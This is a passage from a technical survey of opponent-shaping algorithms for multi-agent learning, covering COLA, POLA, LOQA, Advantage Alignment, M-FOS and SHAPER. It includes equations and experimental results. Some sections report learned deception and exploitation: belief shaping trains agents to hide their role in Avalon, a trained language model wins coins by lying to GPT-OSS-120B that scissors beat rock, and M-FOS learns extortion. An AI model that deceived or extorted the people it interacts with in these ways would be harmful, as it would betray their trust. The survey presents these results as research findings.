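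Solutions may also not be unique. With a rate of 1, one solution in the tandem game is f₁ = f₂ = −(x + y − 2)/2, which takes the pair to x + y = 2 in one step. Another is f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1), which triples the pair's distance from x + y = −1 at every step, so the forces grow without limit. Both agents predict correctly in either case. In the experiments, separate training runs of COLA found similar solutions, but there is no theoretical reason to expect the better one.

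Consistency more clearly helps convergence at high look-ahead rates. The zero-sum game L₁ = xy, L₂ = −xy has its only equilibrium at zero. At a rate of 1, a LOLA step doubles the squared distance from this equilibrium, whereas a step of the linear consistent rule reduces it to two ninths of its previous value. The paper proves that the linear consistent rule converges at every rate, while LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1.

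COLA's cooperation in the IPD is weak evidence for the value of consistency. Every method tested defected at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total reward, but LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat too. COLA's networks also satisfied the consistency equations much less accurately in the IPD than in most of the other games.

COLA did better in a version of the ultimatum game where one player offers either an equal split of 10 dollars or an 8–2 split in its own favour, and the other can reject the unequal offer and leave both with nothing. Only COLA consistently reached the equal split at a high look-ahead rate, though all methods reached the unequal one at low rates. In a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, COLA swerved while SOS and LOLA with the first-order expansion crashed. But LOLA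 without the expansion also swerved, so inconsistency doesn't explain those crashes.

COLA needs the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients. It also needs the opponent to follow the update function that was trained alongside its own, because its prediction of the opponent's update is again wrong against a naive learner. Willi (2026), one of COLA's developers, lists several open questions in the thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, including how to choose among consistent solutions, what besides consistency would make shaping stable, and how to make the second derivatives practical to compute for large neural networks.

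### Measuring steps by changes in behaviour

LOLA is sensitive to how an agent's own policy is represented, as well as to its model of the opponent. Zhao and colleagues took neural networks that had the same architecture and produced the same IPD policy, but had different weights. After a single LOLA update, the networks' policies were very different.

The cause is the way a gradient step measures distance. A gradient step is the best move according to a straight-line approximation of the objective, minus a penalty for the squared distance moved in parameter space. Rewriting the parameters changes that distance even if behaviour stays the same. Proximal LOLA (POLA), the repair by Zhao and colleagues, instead penalises the change in the policy's action probabilities. It also uses the actual objective in place of the straight-line approximation. Agent 1 chooses the new policy π that maximises

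V₁(π, R(π)) − β_out D(π₁, π),

where R(π) is the opponent's predicted reply, the policy ρ that maximises

V₂(π, ρ) − β_in D(π₂, ρ).

π₁ and π₂ are the current policies, and D measures how far a new policy departs from the current one. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The constants β_out and β_in set the strength of the penalties.

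In the favour game from the previous section, modelling agent 2's probability y as a logistic function made its predicted step one sixteenth as large. In POLA, by contrast, if β_in is 10 and x = y = 0.5, the predicted rise in y is about 0.0125 whether or not y is modelled this way, because the penalty depends only on y. But POLA still requires an assumption about how far the opponent will move, which is now set by β_in instead of the look-ahead rate. Reciprocity grows from this starting point only if β_in is below about 3.5.

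Zhao and colleagues prove that, if each maximisation has a unique solution, policies that behave identically still behave identically after an update. Neural networks violate this condition when different weights give the same policy. They don't consider this a practical problem, because their algorithms only approximate the maximisation with repeated gradient steps.

The simpler approximation, outer POLA, still predicts a single naive gradient step for the opponent. It applies the new penalty only to the shaper's own policy and takes gradient steps until that policy stops changing. Zhao and colleagues compared it with LOLA in a memory-one IPD equivalent to the one Foerster and colleagues used. The table gives the probabilities of cooperation after training, averaged over 20 runs and both agents.

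| Method and policy representation | After mutual cooperation | After only the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| LOLA, table in different coordinates | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Outer POLA, table | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Outer POLA, table in different coordinates | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Outer POLA sustains mutual cooperation under all three representations, but its response to defection varies. With a neural network, it often cooperates after only the opponent has defected, but rarely after both players have. An opponent that kept defecting against a policy with these average cooperation probabilities would therefore meet cooperation in only about 4 per cent of rounds. LOLA's failure with neural networks also depends on the payoffs. When Zhao and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating, LOLA's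 probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation rose to 0.97.

For larger games, POLA-DiCE adds both penalties to the LOLA-DiCE procedure and repeats it many times within each update. Zhao and colleagues tested it with recurrent networks in an IPD where agents could react to the whole history. POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with one another, while LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to always defect. Against a program that always defected, POLA-DiCE agents mostly defected too, so their cooperation was conditional.

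In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE agents came close to the maximum cooperative score of one third of a point per step. LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect, and their training then became very unstable. POLA-DiCE agents also scored close to 0, the best possible result, against a program that always took the nearest coin. These results are better than LOLA's with neural networks, but the agents trained only in self-play, and their other opponents were fixed programs.

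POLA also works without direct access to the opponent's parameters. POLA agents' cooperation stayed at 1.00 in the IPD test where a change of coordinates in the opponent model had cut LOLA's to 0.23. With models fitted to observed actions, POLA-DiCE did about as well in the full-history IPD as with access to the opponent's parameters, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. POLA-DiCE still needed the opponent's rewards and a simulator of the game.

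POLA doesn't make the agents' predictions consistent, because each agent assumes the other will take a proximal step without shaping. COLA and SOS still depend on how policies are parameterised. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the methods but leave this to future work.

POLA-DiCE requires a lot of computation. In both larger games, a full update used 200 steps on the shaper's objective, each with two simulated steps by the opponent. Every step used a batch of 2,000 episodes, so each agent's update required 1.2 million simulated episodes. One training run in the Coin Game, on a three-by-three grid, took about 24 hours on a GPU.

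## Shaping through an opponent's values, rewards and beliefs

POLA-DiCE uses most of its computation to simulate how the opponent learns. A shaper can avoid this simulation by using a simpler model of how the opponent responds, for example that the opponent favours actions with high values, plays a best response or updates a belief. These models need less computation and less access to the opponent, but each fails when the opponent doesn't behave as assumed.

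### LOQA

An action value, Q, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and then follows its usual policy. Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA) assumes that the opponent favours actions with high values. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, model the probability that the opponent takes action b in situation s as

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

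where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions. This formula is called a softmax. The opponent's action values depend on how the shaper will react, so the shaper can change the modelled policy by changing its own.

Consider an IPD in which only this round and the next count. Suppose the shaper cooperates half the time in this round and the opponent will cooperate half the time in the next. Cooperating now lowers the opponent's payoff in this round by 1.5 on average. If the shaper ignores the opponent's move, the opponent has an 18 per cent chance of cooperating under the model. If the shaper will copy the move, cooperating now also raises the opponent's payoff in the next round by 3.5 on average, and the chance rises to 88 per cent.

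The shaper follows the gradient

Σₜ A₁(t) [∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)],

where A₁(t) is its advantage at time t, and aₜ and bₜ are the two agents' actions. Without the π̂₂ term, this is the ordinary policy gradient. The π̂₂ term makes the opponent more likely, according to the model, to repeat actions that turned out well for the shaper. To estimate it, LOQA multiplies each later reward of the opponent by the scores of the shaper's actions in between. It needs no second derivatives and no simulated learning steps.

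LOQA needs both agents' actions, the opponent's rewards and the opponent's action values, which the shaper can estimate. It doesn't need the opponent's policy parameters or learning rate. However, its softmax model assumes how strongly the opponent responds to differences between action values. Doubling every reward leaves the game's incentives unchanged but doubles those differences, so the modelled opponent favours higher-valued actions more strongly.

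Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA agents in self-play. In the Coin Game, the agents also trained against copies saved earlier in training. In the memory-one IPD, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. After long training, nearly every game was fully cooperative, and the agents became less likely to retaliate against a defection. In the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, they averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. They averaged −0.05 against an agent that always defected, while POLA averaged −0.03. Training took 2 hours on a GPU, compared with 8 hours for POLA.

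LOQA's advantage was larger on bigger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. Each method was run three times per grid size. Every LOQA run reached the highest performance threshold on grids up to six by six, and two of the three did on a seven-by-seven grid. No run of POLA or M-FOS, a method described in the next section, reached it on any grid larger than three by three. Both methods used their published settings at every size, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

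### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce LOQA's shaping term to a product of the two agents' advantages. They add a factor β for the opponent's responsiveness, so that log π̂₂(b | s) equals βQ₂(s, b) minus a constant that depends only on the situation. Since the shaper's advantages average zero in every situation, this constant drops out on average. The shaping term becomes

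β Σₜ γᵗ A₁(t) ∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ).

Q₂ is the opponent's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The derivation keeps only the effect of the shaper's later actions, which the policy gradient formula gives, on average, as

∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ A₂(k) ∇₁ log π₁(aₖ | sₖ), summed over all k later than t.

Substituting this into the shaping term and collecting everything that multiplies the score of a single shaper action gives that action a weight proportional to the sum of the shaper's earlier advantages times the opponent's current advantage. The shaper can therefore run a standard policy gradient method, such as PPO, with its own advantage A₁(t) replaced by

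A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t), summed over all k earlier than t.

The powers of γ inside the brackets give older advantages less weight, although strictly the derivation weights them all equally. Duque and colleagues' implementation uses a plain sum divided by 1 + t, which they found worked better.

The signs determine whether the added term makes the shaper's current action more or less likely:

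| Shaper's past advantages | Opponent's current advantage | Shaper's current action becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely |
| Negative | Negative | More likely |

The shaper learns to help the opponent after things have gone well for the shaper, and to hurt the opponent after they have gone badly.

In the IPD, this leads from random play towards tit-for-tat. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time regardless of history, so each expects 2.25 per round, and ignore discounting. In the second round, choosing to cooperate costs the shaper 1.5 on average and gains the opponent 3.5. The modified advantage therefore favours cooperating by 3.5βS − 1.5, where S is the shaper's advantage in the first round. With β = 1, the values are:

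| First round | S | Net push towards cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Only the shaper defected | 2.75 | 8.1 |
| Only the opponent defected | −2.25 | −9.4 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −5.9 |

The shaper learns to cooperate if the opponent cooperated and to defect if the opponent defected. If β were below about 0.57, the shaper would also learn to defect after mutual cooperation. The rule does not depend on who caused a good result, so the strongest push towards cooperating comes after the shaper has exploited the opponent.

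Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term is also a sum of products of advantages, under a restrictive condition on how the policies are parameterised. They also prove that the term their own method adds is zero at a Nash equilibrium. It therefore doesn't push agents away from such points, as LOLA's term tends to, but it won't move them away from mutual defection once they are fully there.

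The method needs both agents' actions and rewards during training to learn a value function for each agent. It also works with continuous actions, for which LOQA's softmax requires an intractable integral. It handles more than two players by having the shaper add up the other agents' advantages.

Advantage Alignment agents with recurrent networks learned policies close to tit-for-tat in the IPD. In the Coin Game, with a penalty of 3 instead of the usual 2, they did about as well as LOQA agents. Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two agents claim shares of items that they value differently. Ordinary PPO agents claimed as much as they could of every item. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated but could not defend themselves against greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that always claimed the maximum.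 Training was unstable, though, and the results come from the best checkpoint of each run, not the last.

The largest test used Commons Harvest Open, a version of Harvest in which seven agents see only nearby pixels. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents had a normalised score of 1.63, against 0.94 for the best competing method. It guarded a bush, zapped any agent that approached and ate with moderate restraint. With β doubled, agents in most runs learned to leave some apples on every bush, which earned the group more but did poorly against greedy agents. A high score in this test therefore doesn't imply reciprocal cooperation. Some later attempts to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment results have also failed.

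### Training against a best responder

*Best Response Shaping* (2024), which inspired LOQA, assumes that the opponent adapts fully to the shaper instead of taking one small step. The shaper maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂*(θ₁)),

where θ₂*(θ₁) is the opponent policy that earns the most against θ₁. Finding a new best response for every change in θ₁ would be too slow, so a neural network called the detective approximates it. As Aghajohari and colleagues describe it, the detective bases its choice on the returns from simulated games between the shaper and a random opponent. The shaper then uses a policy gradient estimate that includes the effect of its own policy on the detective's actions. This requires a simulator and the opponent's reward function, but not the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

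A best responder in the IPD defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with tit-for-tat if the future matters enough, so the shaper has a reason to learn retaliation. It may also have a reason to learn extortion. In the favour game from the LOLA section, agent 2's best response is to do every favour as long as agent 1 returns more than a third of them. Agent 1 therefore does best by returning barely more than a third. It then earns about 2.67 and agent 2 gets almost nothing, whereas full cooperation would give each of them 2.

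*Best Response Shaping* adds self-play to encourage cooperative policies and proves it equivalent to self-play with reward sharing. In the favour game, sharing would work against extortion because the combined reward keeps rising as agent 1 returns more favours. So the resulting cooperation comes partly from this added objective, not only from shaping a rational opponent.

### Rewarding reciprocity directly

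A Reciprocator is an agent that earns a bonus for returning the influence that others have had on its reward. It does so through ordinary actions in the game, without the payments between agents that later sections describe. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, define the influence of agent i's action on agent j as

Iᵢⱼ = Qⱼ(actual actions) − average of Qⱼ over agent i's usual actions,

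with everyone else's actions held fixed. This separates what agent i did from the Reciprocator's own contribution, which the sum of past advantages in Advantage Alignment does not. The Reciprocator, r, keeps a running balance of influence received minus influence returned:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + Iᵢᵣ(t) − Iᵣᵢ(t).

The agent receives a bonus of B(t − 1) × Iᵣᵢ(t), which is positive when it helps another agent that has helped it on balance, or harms one that has harmed it.

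For example, suppose both agents usually cooperate half the time in the IPD, but in the first round the opponent defects while the Reciprocator cooperates. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it would expect from cooperating, so the opponent's influence on it is −1.5. The opponent gets 5 instead of the 3 it would expect from defecting, so the Reciprocator's influence on it is 2, and the balance falls to −3.5. If the Reciprocator then defects while the opponent cooperates, its influence is −1.5 and its bonus is 5.25. If both agents had cooperated in the first round, each would have influenced the other by 1.5, so the balance would be zero and there would be no bonus in the next round.

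A Reciprocator needs to see the full state and every agent's actions and rewards, but it doesn't need a model of how the other agents learn. Its designer must choose how heavily to weight the bonus relative to the game's own reward. The Reciprocator updates its estimates of usual behaviour slowly, using many past episodes, because an opponent could otherwise manipulate those estimates by changing its own policy.

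Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in an IPD where mutual cooperation gives −1 each, as in the LOLA experiments. With exact gradients, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. Both scores are well above the −1.98 that naive learners get against each other. Against M-FOS, the Reciprocator got −1.06 and M-FOS got −0.98, only a small advantage for M-FOS.

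Cooperation was less steady with sampled play. As the naive learner became predictable, its actual behaviour matched its usual behaviour, so its cooperation no longer counted as positive influence. The bonus shrank and the Reciprocator began to defect. The naive learner then defected more in response. This restored the bonus and eventually cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

In the Coin Game, a Reciprocator with no pre-training led a naive PPO learner to collect its own colour at much higher rates than M-FOS did. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 for LOLA with opponent modelling, a figure taken from the LOLA paper. The comparison is uncertain because they give the penalty for losing a coin as 1 in one place and 2 in another. They also acknowledge the objection that giving both agents the bonus effectively changes the game.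 The test against a naive learner is better evidence of shaping because that learner had only its ordinary reward.

### Shaping what observers believe

In hidden-role games, an agent's actions reveal information about which side it is on. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* models each other agent as an observer with a probability for every role the shaper might have. After seeing action a, the observer updates its belief in role z by Bayes' rule:

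new belief in z ∝ π(a | situation, z) × old belief in z.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the shaper is a spy. It then sees the shaper make a move that spies make 80 per cent of the time and loyal players make 20 per cent of the time, so its estimate of that chance rises to 80 per cent. If spies made the move only 40 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise to 67 per cent. A spy can therefore reduce suspicion by making the move less often, but it loses the move's benefit each time it holds back.

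The shaper learns a value function V(situation, beliefs) that predicts its future reward from its own observations and the observers' estimated beliefs. It then simulates k belief updates and adds the gradient of the resulting value to its PPO updates. This gives it an incentive to hide its role from enemies or reveal it to allies, whichever leads to more reward.

The shaper needs its own action probabilities for every role and an estimate of what each observer can see, but not the observers' parameters. The model assumes that observers know how players in each role behave. If the shaper's estimated log-probabilities are wrong by at most ε per step, the error in an observer's belief can reach 2kε after k steps, so looking further ahead can make the gradient worse.

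The main test was Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. The shaper won 34 per cent of games with ordinary PPO and 24 per cent with an older method that rewards deception directly. It won 56 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points, using belief shaping with a separate estimate of each observer's view and k = 1. Results in the other games were less clear. In Rescue-the-General, where one team hunts a general whom another tries to rescue, the win rate rose from 10 to 21 per cent with k = 3, but the standard error was 14 points. With k = 5, the win rate fell to 7 per cent. In a four-player Coin Game, the gain over PPO was within the margin of error.

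In all these experiments, the opponents trained alongside the shaper, and the study didn't compare belief shaping with LOLA or Advantage Alignment. Belief shaping also works by influencing what observers infer during a game, so the results are weaker evidence about steering what they learn across games.

### Advantage Alignment with language models

LOLA is impractical for large language models because its computational cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment changes only the weights in an ordinary policy gradient update. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted it to models that play and negotiate in text. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

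- The IPD, with the payoffs used here. The prompts called the actions A and B and did not name the game, so that models could not simply recall the standard strategy.
- Split No-Comm, in which the players propose how to divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide ten coins. Each is dealt a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each and then make proposals at the same time. Both hands and proposals are revealed before the next round.

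In both splitting games, players receive items in proportion to their claims when the claims total more than is available. If both players claim all the coins in Trust-and-Split, they get five each and average 27.5 per round. If they are honest about their hands and the player with the losing hand claims nothing, they average 50, provided each wins half the hands.

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own reward in self-play. All of them learned to play greedily in all three games. In the IPD, the models tended to cooperate before training and received higher rewards than mutual defection gives, but they lost both the tendency and the rewards during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then claimed every coin.

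The language-model version of Advantage Alignment makes two main changes:

1. It estimates advantages without a learned value function, which tends to be unreliable in language-model training. It plays several complete games with the same random seed, so that the players face the same hands or item values. A player's advantage in a round is its return from that round onwards minus the average return in the other games of the group.
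2. In half the games, the opponent is a version of the agent saved earlier in training. Storage is cheap because training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

Every token, or piece of text, that the model produces in a turn gets the same modified advantage. Training requires both players' rewards, but the trained model receives only the information an ordinary player would.

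Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way in eight runs per game. In the IPD, the agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to an agent that always defected. The table gives average rewards per round in the splitting games. The cooperators in Split No-Comm followed a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

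| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy agent | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator against greedy agent | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents but exploited unconditional cooperators, most clearly in Split No-Comm. A simple prompt to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

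Testing against a fixed set of opponents may miss weaknesses that a learner would find. Piche and colleagues trained new Qwen agents with ordinary reinforcement learning in Trust-and-Split, against opponents that did not learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner started to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. In one trick, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern.

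Against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the learners could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that cooperation was the best reply those learners could find. But the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B favours Advantage Alignment, because its agents had trained on the game and the larger model had not. The opponents were also fixed, so the test measures the strategy that training produced, not the ability to steer an opponent while both are learning.

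Piche and colleagues then removed each component in turn, using three runs for each variant. The table gives the average rewards in self-play:

| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

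Only the alignment term made a large difference in every game. Setting β too high caused a different problem, because agents could increase the alignment term by making their own advantages negative. The product of two negative advantages is positive (as in the sign table), so the term can also reward an agent for harming its opponent while doing badly itself.

In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs averaged 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of 50. With Olmo3 7B Instruct and the same settings, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and produced malformed text, so the successful results come from a single model family.

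## Learning to shape across an opponent's training

Most of the methods so far assume something about how the opponent responds, such as a gradient step of known size or a preference for actions with high values. A shaper can instead learn how the opponent responds from experience, by playing against an opponent throughout that opponent's training, then starting again with a fresh opponent and trying something else. It needs no formula for the opponent's learning, and it can account for effects that appear only after many updates.

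### The meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat shaping as a meta-game, in which one step is a whole episode of the original game:

| Part of the meta-game | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| State | Both agents' current policies |
| Action | The policy the shaper will use in the next episode |
| Reward | The shaper's total reward in that episode |
| Change of state | The opponent's learning update, together with the shaper's new policy |

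A trial is a fixed number of episodes against one opponent. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the usual timing, in which the opponent updates its parameters after every episode and the shaper updates its own only when the trial ends. The next trial begins with a newly initialised opponent.

The favour game from the LOLA section makes a small meta-game. Suppose agent 2 starts by doing favours half the time (y = 0.5) and takes naive gradient steps of size 0.1. If agent 1 returns favours with probability x, it earns y(3 − x) in that episode, and y then changes by 0.1(3x − 1), up to a maximum of 1. Over a trial of ten episodes, agent 1 earns the following totals:

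| Agent 1's plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Return no favours | 4.5 |
| Return half of them | 18.1 |
| Return all of them | 18.2 |
| Return two thirds of them | 19.8 |
| Return all for three episodes, then a third | 22.9 |
| The same, but return none in the last two episodes | 23.2 |

Agent 1 can find the better plans without knowing how y changes, by playing many trials and moving towards plans that give higher totals. Unlike LOLA, the shaper doesn't have to differentiate the opponent's update, because in the meta-game that update is part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs only samples of the environment's behaviour.

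The last two plans also show the benefit of a longer view, since agent 1 first gives up reward to make agent 2 generous and later gains from that generosity.

### M-FOS

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), trains a meta-policy, a neural network that chooses the shaper's policy for each episode. It works as follows:

1. Give both agents new random policies.
2. Let them play an episode.
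3. Let the opponent update its policy with its own learning algorithm, and let the meta-policy choose the shaper's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trial ends.
5. Change the meta-policy to increase the shaper's total reward per trial, and return to step 1.

For step 5, Lu and colleagues used either PPO or a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps the versions that score best.

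M-FOS's observations depend on the game. In the matrix games, the meta-policy's input is both agents' complete policies from the previous episode. In the IPD, each policy is five probabilities, and the meta-policy directly outputs the shaper's next five. M-FOS therefore doesn't need the opponent's learning rule or rewards in these games, but it does need the opponent's policy. The two policies must also be enough to determine the opponent's next update. This held for every opponent tested, but it would fail for one whose optimiser uses momentum, because the update would also depend on earlier steps.

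Policies in the Coin Game are neural networks, which are too large to use as inputs or outputs in this way. Instead, M-FOS uses a recurrent meta-policy to turn a batch of games from the last episode into a short vector. A second recurrent network takes this vector as an extra input while it plays the next episode. This version observes only the effects of the opponent's past actions.

The IPD experiments used trials of 100 episodes and the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments, where each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Rewards are per round, with M-FOS's reward listed first. M-MAML is a baseline that optimizes only an initial policy, by differentiating through all the later naive updates of both agents.

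| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

In the same study, LOLA earned −1.30 against a naive learner, which earned −1.52. M-MAML also accounts for the whole trial, but earned only −1.25 against a naive learner. Much of M-FOS's advantage therefore seems to come from being able to change policy in every episode.

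The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. M-FOS causes this by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates enough, then alternating between defection and an extortion-like policy. The learner moves only one gradient step at a time, so it is always responding to a policy that M-FOS has already abandoned. M-FOS also earned −0.71 against an opponent that saw its next policy and played the best response to it, using a policy close to extortion, which the next section covers.

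Lu and colleagues' main results give the better outcome from the two training methods for each pairing, so they include the −0.73 against LOLA. That result shows LOLA can be exploited, but only the genetic algorithm produced an agent that did so. The agent trained with PPO reached mutual cooperation with LOLA.

In matching pennies, M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round from a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA. LOLA moved towards even play, whereas M-FOS kept drawing the learner into predictable behaviour. The exception to M-FOS's advantage was a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. LOLA usually went straight after a single update, so M-FOS, which had started from a random policy, could only swerve, and it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its first policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5, so the agent that first threatened to go straight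 had the advantage.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.6. Two PPO learners scored 4.3 each. Over a trial, M-FOS exploited the PPO learner, which picked up a growing share of its own colour.

### Cooperation between two M-FOS agents

M-FOS avoids LOLA's regress to higher orders because neither agent differentiates through the other's learning. But two meta-policies that train together are again independent learners, and the outcome depends heavily on their initialization.

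Lu and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. An M-FOS agent plays against a naive learner with probability λ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise. λ starts at 1 and falls slowly to 0 during training, so that the agents stay close to the best response to the current mixture of opponents. The idea comes from the tracing procedure, a game-theoretic method for choosing among equilibria that starts from a shared expectation of how others will play.

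After this training, two M-FOS agents cooperated almost fully in the IPD, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and scored −1.01 each. In the Coin Game they scored 20.6 each. But both agents went through the same curriculum, so these results don't show what would happen if separate designers each trained a shaper on naive learners and the two shapers then met.

### A single fixed policy

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler shaper that keeps one policy throughout the opponent's training. An inner loop trains a randomly initialised learner against the fixed policy for 50 gradient steps and adds up the shaper's returns. An outer loop then adjusts the policy to increase that sum, and the next inner loop starts with a new learner.

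They tested two ways of making the adjustment. One differentiates through all 50 of the learner's steps, which requires white-box access. The other uses evolution strategies, which need only the final sums. It adds random noise ε to the policy's parameters, runs a complete inner loop for each of 256 noisy copies, and estimates the gradient as the average of ε times the sum R that each copy earned. The update therefore moves the policy toward the copies that earned more.

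A fixed policy has to balance teaching the learner against profiting from it, and the best balance depends on how long the learner trains. In the ten-episode favour game, the best fixed policy is to return about two thirds of all favours. Over 100 episodes, the best share is about 44 per cent, because agent 1 can teach more slowly. As the trial grows longer, the best share falls towards one third, where agent 2 only breaks even.

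Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions of the method on 12 symmetric two-player games, comparing them with several standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defecting. They also compared the differentiable version with LOLA. Both versions did at least as well as the best comparison strategy in every game, and much better in the prisoner's dilemma.

The study also tested the method with people. Four participants chose how much to pay into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent, and the trained agent decided how to divide it. In 236 groups of four, this agent produced higher total welfare than equal, random or proportional division. The study removed 39 per cent of responses because random actions had replaced participants who dropped out. The agent's objective was the participants' welfare, and it controlled the payouts, so the experiment provides little evidence about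 a self-interested player shaping its equals.

### Memory within and across episodes

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things a shaper may need to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which tit-for-tat needs to retaliate. Context is what has happened in earlier episodes of the trial, which shows how the opponent is learning. The Good Shepherd has at most one round of history and no context. M-FOS has both, but needs two networks for them.

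The SHAPER method uses one recurrent network that acts directly in the game. The network keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a trial ends, so the same memory holds both history and context. Evolution strategies adjust the network's parameters after each trial.

Opponents usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel, so the memory of any one game doesn't contain everything that went into an opponent's update. SHAPER can therefore average its memories across the batch. In the matrix games, averaging helped only M-FOS, which learned the IPD faster. COALA-PG, which the next section covers, also deals with opponents that learn from batches.

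Khan and colleagues trained each shaper against naive learners, then tested it against new ones without updating it further. Rewards are per round in the finite matrix games. In the grid games, they are per episode, and the M-FOS figures are for the version trained with evolution strategies. The shaper's reward is listed first.

| Shaper | Finite IPD | Finite matching pennies | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
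|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| The Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

The Good Shepherd fails in matching pennies because the learner can learn the best response to any fixed policy with a predictable pattern. A shaper with memory can change its play as the learner adapts.

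Two further tests separated the effects of the different kinds of memory. In the first, the IPD opponent stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and earned −0.8 per round, while a version without context earned −1.25. In the second, Khan and colleagues cleared SHAPER's memory between episodes of matching pennies. This cut its reward from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds, but had no effect when they lasted 100. A long episode evidently contains enough information about the opponent's current policy to make up for the missing context.

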